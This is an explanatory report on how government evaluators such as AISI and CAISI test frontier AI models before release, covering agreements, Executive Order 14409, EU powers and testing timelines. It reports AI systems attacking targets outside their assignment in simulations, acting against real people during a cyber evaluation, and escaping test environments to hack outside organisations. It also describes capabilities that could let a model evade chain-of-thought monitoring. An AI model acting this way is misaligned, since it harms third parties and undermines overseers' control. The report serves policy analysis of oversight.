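# Pre-deployment consultation between AI developers and government evaluators in practice

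## What pre-deployment consultation is and who takes part

Pre-deployment consultation is an exchange between an AI developer and a government body about a new model before its release. It usually includes hands-on testing by government staff. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". AISI used simulated security exercises to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. The filters that normally block such attacks were off so that testers could see what the model would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, all confined to the simulation,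 and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

AISI had no power to demand the model or delay its release. Leading developers let the institute test their models voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The arrangements in the United States are also voluntary.

### How it differs from licensing and from other testing

Neither the UK nor the US has a general rule that a company needs permission before it can sell an AI model. Medicines do fall under a licensing system of this kind. A drug maker may talk to the regulator early on, but those talks lead up to an application that the regulator can refuse. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*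 (2026) places the order short of licensing or compulsory clearance.

In practice, the line between voluntary consultation and licensing is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took two new models offline that same month, within days of unveiling them, because a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic restore one of them, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". For a few weeks, the US had something close to licensing, although it had no licensing law. The request to OpenAI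 was voluntary only in a limited sense, because the government had just forced a competitor's models offline.

Consultation also differs from the testing that developers do themselves. OpenAI's staff ran a long series of evaluations on Astra, many of them more demanding than anything an outsider could arrange at short notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which they asked the model to break into a widely used web browser without expert hints. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, its risks and the tests behind both.) The model had a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A developer has the deepest access and the most computing power, but it also has an interest in launching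 its product.

Private outside evaluators are another group. For Astra, OpenAI brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluators can get access as deep as any government's. SecureBio, for example, worked with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals. Consultation differs from private evaluation because the tester is a state body, with a public mandate and direct contact with ministers and security agencies, not because the tester gets deeper access.

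### The British and American evaluators

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It dates its work from November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, meaning the most advanced models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

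The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation that tests models before and after release, advises policymakers, publishes research and funds research by others. It does not grant approvals, though that could change. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. AISI still lists research on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how they influence people's views and how society can adapt to them, as well as on cyber attacks, so its programme is broader than the change from "safety" to "security" in its name suggests.

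The American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie explained in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that it stayed within NIST and became industry's main contact point in government for testing. In September 2026 the White House began a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence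 (CAISSI). From here on, this report uses CAISI for every period.

The mission changed along with the names. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, towards security against threats like cyber attacks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, looks for hidden back doors in adversaries' systems, and represents the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last task fits poorly with the others, because one small centre must both evaluate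 the industry's products and shield the industry from foreign rules. Like AISI, CAISI cannot compel a developer to take part. The June restrictions on Anthropic came from CAISI's parent department and the president.

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and several other countries also have institutes, and many of these belong to an international network. According to NIST, the US hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. Public documents show regular access to unreleased models only for the British and American institutes.

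### What they test and what a government can add

Most tests fall into four fields. Cyber tests measure how far a model can help with attacks on computer systems or carry them out alone. Biological and chemical tests measure whether it could help someone make a weapon. Loss-of-control tests check for abilities that would let a model escape or resist human oversight. Safeguard tests measure how well training, filters and monitoring stop a model from giving harmful help. In these, testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get past the safeguards.

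The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models in 2023 could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with under a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. They also outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in lab work. AISI broke through the safeguards of every model it tested, though MLex reported that this took 40 times longer than two years before. These figures are now dated, since by September 2026 OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber security. That rating means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

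AISI tested Astra for abilities relevant to loss of control. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and cannot easily disguise it. AISI therefore gave Astra competition mathematics problems and allowed it no written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that rate only on problems that would take under four. AISI also restricted how the models could word their reasoning, and Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so and made no claim about that.

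The usual reason for involving governments, even though developers have more staff and know their models better, is that governments know more about threats. A company can measure how well its model answers questions about pathogens, but it has little way of knowing which missing step holds real attackers back, and some of what governments know about that is secret. In the US, CAISI draws on this knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group it convenes. By May 2026 the taskforce drew on more than ten agencies, including the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense and Energy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may join the tests, and the agreements with developers allow for work in classified settings.

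The argument is good, but outsiders can hardly check it because they can't see classified results. AISI ran its published attack simulations on Astra with Petri, a tool that private laboratories can also use. A clearer advantage is that a government evaluator sees rival companies' models before release and can compare them over time, which no single developer can do.

### One consultation from start to finish

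A consultation begins when the developer tells the evaluator that a model is coming. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also warned the public, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model. But a developer can give no notice, or notify one government and not another. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Stan reported later that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US had tested them. By 11 October the White House had reversed course, according to British press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses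 ban*. It therefore matters what the agreements between developers and evaluators commit them to, and who gets the model first.

The developer usually gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in training. If training or tuning continues afterwards, the public gets a somewhat different model from the one the evaluators tested. The developer also decides how strong the safeguards on the test copy will be. Testers often want a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals or filters weakened or removed, because they can learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. NIST says that developers frequently provide CAISI with such copies. A thorough evaluation also requires a version with full safeguards, so that testers can judge the safeguards themselves.

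The evaluators then run their tests, usually with little time. In its contribution on monitoring to OpenAI's system card, AISI acknowledges that it had little time and completed no tests of Astra as an agent, working through many steps with tools. Yet Astra's ability to act alone was a large part of what made it worrying. Testing is also constrained because the tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the end of September, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Astra was released during that pause.

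The evaluators report their findings to the developer. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI and the companies use the findings to strengthen safeguards. If testers report a jailbreak before launch, the developer can try to fix it before releasing the model. Telling the developer does not necessarily mean that other ministries, allied governments or rival developers hear of it.

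The developer makes the release decision, at least when no one in government pressures it. OpenAI launched Astra with stronger protections than its earlier models had, and explained them by citing its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous abilities. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell how much a government's findings influenced a developer's decisions, even when the developer clearly took precautions.

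Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. OpenAI published its system card on release day, including a summary of AISI's monitoring tests, and revised the card several times that month. AISI published its account of the simulated attacks 25 days after the launch. OpenAI had said on release day that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI's simulations suggested the opposite. The two used different tests, and both results may be right, but anyone deciding in early September whether to trust Astra with a network would have wanted to read them together. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model also has some reason to soften its published criticism of the current one.

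Less has been published in the US. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

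## The agreements that give governments early access

Early access for government evaluators depends on political promises, memoranda between individual companies and governments, and, since June 2026, a US executive order. Only some of these documents are public in full, and a company could withdraw from nearly all of these arrangements without breaking the law.

### Promises from 2023 and 2024

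In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release and let outside experts take part. The promise did not give any government body the right to test the systems. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the Trump administration's framework as a continuation of that approach, now focused on cyber security and national security, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo for clients of the law firm Skadden.

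That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that states should help test the most advanced models before and after release. The British and American institutes followed up with their own memorandum in 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they would develop tests together, share information and exchange staff.

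At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The wording on government testing was much softer. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments, "as appropriate".

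A company that broke one of these promises risked little more than bad press. The Seoul text is public, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with what it signed, but this is harder to do with the American agreements that came next.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements too, working closely with its British counterpart.

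The announcement is a summary. It does not define a "major" model or mention a minimum testing period, a duty on the company to wait for results, or terms for ending the arrangement. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either company could have withheld a model without facing a claim in court. The institute did not announce any duty to test everything the companies offered. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

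The government renegotiated its existing agreements before May 2026. NIST said they had to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions to CAISI, but it did not give a date or list the changes. Its two announcements give some indication of the direction. In 2024 NIST wrote mostly about safety research and reducing risks, while in 2026 it stressed national security and the government's understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

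NIST mentioned the renegotiation on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that five major developers were under agreement, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta. NIST said the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with fast changes in AI and that they support "voluntary product improvements", which means CAISI can recommend a fix but the developer decides whether to make it.

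Despite the agreements' weak terms, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that developers will cooperate without a legal duty, but weaker evidence about early access, because the agreements also cover released models and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release.

### The British memoranda

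The UK publishes the full text of its memoranda with developers, which are mostly about subjects other than early access. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, signed all three memoranda below. Each is voluntary and has no legal force.

Anthropic signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. Most of it concerns online public services, scientific research and support for British start-ups. One paragraph commits the two sides to continue researching the abilities and security risks of AI systems through AISI, but it contains no promise of access to any model. OpenAI's version followed in July, and the corresponding passage in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser. The parties will collaborate on understanding risks,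 and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

Google DeepMind's memorandum, from December 2025, is the only one of the three that promises access. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the memorandum's 36-month term. Neither side defined "priority", which could mean access before release or just a better connection to models that other customers already use.

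These documents cannot be the whole basis for AISI's work, because the Anthropic and OpenAI texts both refer to partnerships with AISI that already existed, without giving their terms. Still, the memorandum Anthropic had signed did not require it to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

The memoranda also treat the government as both an evaluator and a potential customer, roles that a cautious government might keep separate. The Google DeepMind text covers AISI's access to the models and a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to departments. The drafters evidently saw the difficulty, since they added that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in future competitions for contracts. The other two texts have a shorter clause on procurement.

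Microsoft reached agreements with AISI and CAISI at the same time, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* lists collaborative testing of its frontier models among the aims of both agreements, while the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* emphasizes better methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and safeguards, along with research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

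An agreement with a government institute need not involve handing over a model. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Japan AI Safety Institute. The two agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025).

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The departments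 had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the section does not mention CAISI, which already had agreements with five developers.

Under subsection (a), the departments must create a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber tasks. They must also fix a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot work out for itself whether a new model is above it.

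Subsection (b) sets out the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The partners are organisations that get the model before the public does, chiefly so that they can secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before the partners' access, and general release may be later still.

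Under subsection (c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement for a licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. This does limit section 3, but officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

The order sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework or leave halfway through. It also gives participants little legal protection. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked during a review could not sue based on the order alone. A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term.

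The departments appear to have met their deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed the framework was final. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, noted that the White House would not say when companies would start to use it. The framework may not have been entirely final, however. The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, and 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one to settle details. The National Cyber Director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work jointly.

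On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no mention of consequences for breaking it, and reported that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. None of the steps reported gives a government evaluator access to an unreleased model. If anything, the accord favours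 private audit, although its text allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

### How voluntary the American framework is

The prospect of government business is the mildest form of pressure on a developer. Levi and colleagues warn their clients that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts, getting early help with cyber security or becoming a trusted partner itself. This is a law firm's forecast, and the order contains no such rule. But according to the Congressional Research Service, three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Some of those agencies also judge whether a model is covered, so a developer that hopes to sell to them has an obvious reason to give them early access.

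Export controls are much more coercive. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system and thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the government has openly used the power against only one developer. But one use may be enough to make other developers comply, as OpenAI's acceptance of limits on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for its evaluation criteria and question the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

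Reputation is a harder incentive to weigh. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A developer facing that suspicion benefits from being able to say that a government has tested its model. But the fear of looking careless has limits, since Anthropic was willing to let it be known that it had skipped AISI.

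Some developers also want more government testing than they have. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), carried by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Anthropic favours compulsory tests and would let the government block the release of high-risk models, while OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard. It adds that both companies had grown unhappy with what they saw as inconsistent reviews. Such companies may join a voluntary framework because written rules, even secret ones, are easier to plan around than sudden directives.

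So "voluntary" means something different in London than in Washington. Under the published memoranda, AISI has no contracts to withhold, and it has no export controls. If the British and American governments want different things from an American developer, the developer has far more to lose by disappointing the American one. The White House's September request about AISI put OpenAI and Anthropic in that position.

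### Which models the framework misses

A month after Trump signed the order, the Congressional Research Service identified three ways dangerous models could escape review. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, so it was unclear who would pay for the work or carry out the technical parts. Finally, it warned that if federal systems hold sensitive details about many models, attackers have a reason to break into those systems.

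The worry about narrow criteria proved justified within weeks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House decided in August to exempt open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and modify. According to two people at the August meeting whom 高 cites, officials said they would not test such models for now. There is a case for the exemption, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models increase competition and help defenders. But testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded, while a company can add filters to a closed model or switch it off after a problem comes to light.

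The order is also narrow because its threshold measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would never become a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements fill part of this gap, because CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, but only for developers that have signed one. Bills in Congress would go further. The Congressional Research Service cites one, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

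### The European Union's compulsory powers

The EU's AI Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, on the European market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its obligations on these companies. The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and the provider can be required to give access for the evaluation. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model, or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

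Even so, providers do not need approval under the act before they release these models. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Commission has no regular programme of hands-on tests on unreleased models. Before release, it mainly receives paperwork. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out what the paperwork should contain. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

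The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. Signatories write a framework for managing severe risks and, before releasing a model, assess whether it could help with weapons or cyber attacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. They then send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the Commission may read about a model at about the same time the public starts using it. In some cases the full version may follow up to 15 working days later.

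Models that a company uses only in its own research are a harder case. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that a handful of their models had escaped secure test environments and hacked outside organisations. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the act therefore does not cover such testing. The opposite view is that a company that eventually sells a model is responsible for what happened while testing it. This view relies on the act's requirement that providers of the most powerful models manage serious risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission's guidelines date from the start of the main training run. The argument is weaker for a model that never leaves the company. CAISI may have evaluated some models of that kind,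 since its 40 or so evaluations included unreleased models, but only because their developers chose to share them.

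## When evaluators get the model, for how long, and in what order

Where the dates are known, government evaluators have received new models in the last two weeks before release. The public agreements set no minimum testing period, so how long evaluators get depends largely on the developer's launch schedule. Most of what outsiders know about timing comes from system cards and the evaluators' reports, which often leave out the dates.

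### Recorded access, 2024 to 2026

In autumn 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) mentions "a limited period of access" but gives no dates in its account of the method, and the report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) uses the same phrase. Each institute ran its own tests, compared methods with the other and gave the developer its first findings before launch. AISI had already tested an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Jackson quoted.

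Later system cards give more exact figures, many of which appear in miclchen's online list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 search the documents, then spot-checked and corrected the results, so individual entries may be wrong.

For summer 2026, teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that OpenAI had presented its plans and the models' abilities to the US government before launch. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) covered a model that AISI did not get, and Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered three more that the companies launched on 22 September. A dash in the table marks a detail that remains unclear.

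| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access before release | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | AISI | Yes; length — | — | Jackson |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | AISI and CAISI | "Limited period"; dates — | Pre-release version | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | AISI and CAISI | "Limited period"; dates — | Early version without all safeguards | US AISI and UK AISI |
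| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September; under a week of testing | Early snapshot | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week; dates — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days; dates — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week; dates — | — | miclchen |
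| GPT-5.6 | June 2026, to selected customers | US government | Briefing before launch; length of any testing — | — | teiss |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to approved partners | AISI | None | None | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations first | AISI | "Limited amount of testing time" | Cyber filters off in the attack simulations | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | AISI | None, according to press reports | None | Kelly |
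| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | AISI | White House asked OpenAI to withhold them; outcome — | — | Kelly |

Only two rows include the date when access or testing began. This matters because a test can influence a launch only if the developer has time to act on the results. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and tested it for eight days. If those were calendar days, testing ended on a Thursday, and Anthropic had one working day left before it launched the model the following Monday. If they were working days, testing ended on launch day. Outsiders cannot make even this rough estimate for the other models in the table.

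Access also did not get longer as models improved. AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor ten weeks later. Some private evaluators have had more time than either institute is known to have had. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and spent three weeks on its evaluation.

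### What fits into five days and into thirty

Testers need time partly because their first attempt often goes wrong. In the 2024 tests, staff first ran a small practice set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected their prompts and test environments, ran the full set and reviewed the results. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and some problems remained after the full run, so staff made more repairs and ran everything again. If they had stopped after the first full run, they might have reported that o1 could not do something when only the test setup had failed.

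Both 2024 reports warn that ordinary users, who have more time, would probably get more out of the models than the testers did. For Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI also expected users to get past the safeguards more thoroughly. A short test is therefore much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it does not. A jailbreak found on the second day is a valid finding however little time the testers had, but failing to find one in three days is weak evidence that none exists, especially now that safeguards take much longer to break.

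This example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumed except those from a named test. Suppose ten government testers receive a model on a Monday, a week before its planned release. They spend Monday connecting the model to their tools and trying practice tasks, and Tuesday fixing problems. On Wednesday they run hacking challenges on the scale of CAISI's test of o1, which had 40 tasks, ten attempts at each and up to 100 steps per attempt. If a step takes 30 seconds and 50 attempts run at once, all 400 attempts finish in under seven hours.

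Reading the records takes much longer. At half an hour each, 400 records take 200 hours, so five people reading all day Thursday get through 80. The other five look for jailbreaks from Tuesday to Thursday, and on Friday everyone writes up the findings. If someone notices on Thursday afternoon that a broken tool spoiled the results, the team has no time for a second run.

In 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, the same team could read every record, improve its tools and run the challenges several times. Its experts could invent new attacks instead of mostly trying known ones. Long tasks would also become practical. In OpenAI's internal browser test, Astra needed a total of 41 hours to attack the official release. A team that learned from each attempt before starting the next could make two in the working week and about 16 in the month.

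Thirty days might also be enough for a small study with human participants. The team could, for example, ask novices to plan a laboratory procedure on paper and compare those who had the model's help with those who didn't. But it would need to recruit the participants and get ethical approval before receiving the model. Studies in a real laboratory usually take longer. OpenAI launched Astra before the evidence from such studies was complete, and noted in the system card that laboratory studies might still change its conclusion about the model's biological risk.

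| Kind of test (illustrative) | 5 working days | 30 calendar days | If the model changes before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | One full run | Several runs with better tools | Run all of them again |
| Expert red-teaming | Three days, mostly known attacks | About three weeks, with new attacks | Retry the attacks that worked, then search for new ones |
| Agent tasks of about 40 hours | Two attempts in a row | About 16 in a row | Repeat the most worrying ones |
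| Study with human participants | None | A small study on paper, if prepared in advance | Usually no time to repeat it |

How much the evaluators have to repeat depends on what the developer changed. If the developer only adds filters around the same model, the evaluators must test the safeguards again, but their results from a reduced-safeguard version still hold. Further training changes the model itself and could affect any of the results. For this reason, US AISI and UK AISI made no claims about other versions of o1, and they noted that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many tests.

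Versions can also change within days. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, according to miclchen. If a new version arrived on the third day of a five-day test, the testers would lose most of their work. A developer that cannot freeze the model could at least tell the testers what it changed.

### Late and missing access

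Developers sometimes admit to giving evaluators access late. Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch and called this "fairly short notice", as miclchen records.

Apollo Research got Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch and had even less time for testing. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. This was sensible, because readers can mistake a brief report with few findings for evidence that the model is safe. AISI did something similar with Astra when it listed the tests it had been unable to complete.

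The best-known case before 2026 of evaluators not getting early access was Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, but only after release. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on the spirit of the Seoul text than on its loose wording, which set no date for outside evaluations. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the UK that December did not clearly promise access before release either.

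Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, citing The New York Times, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were already giving the US government early access to their models before Trump signed his executive order. Meta was the only holdout, and officials were urging it to submit its models.

### How the American window shrank from 90 days to 30

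Under the June 2026 order, officials can examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, if the developer agrees. The May draft allowed up to 90. According to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry and thought the order was otherwise much the same as the draft. BGR's account is not an official drafting history.

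Companies have reasons to want 14 days. Each extra week delays their income and delays defenders who could use the model to repair their systems. The longer an unreleased model stays on government computers, the more chances a thief has to copy it. Fourteen days would still be longer than any government test of known length in the table above. But that is only ten working days, which is too short for most work with human participants and leaves little time to start again if the model changes.

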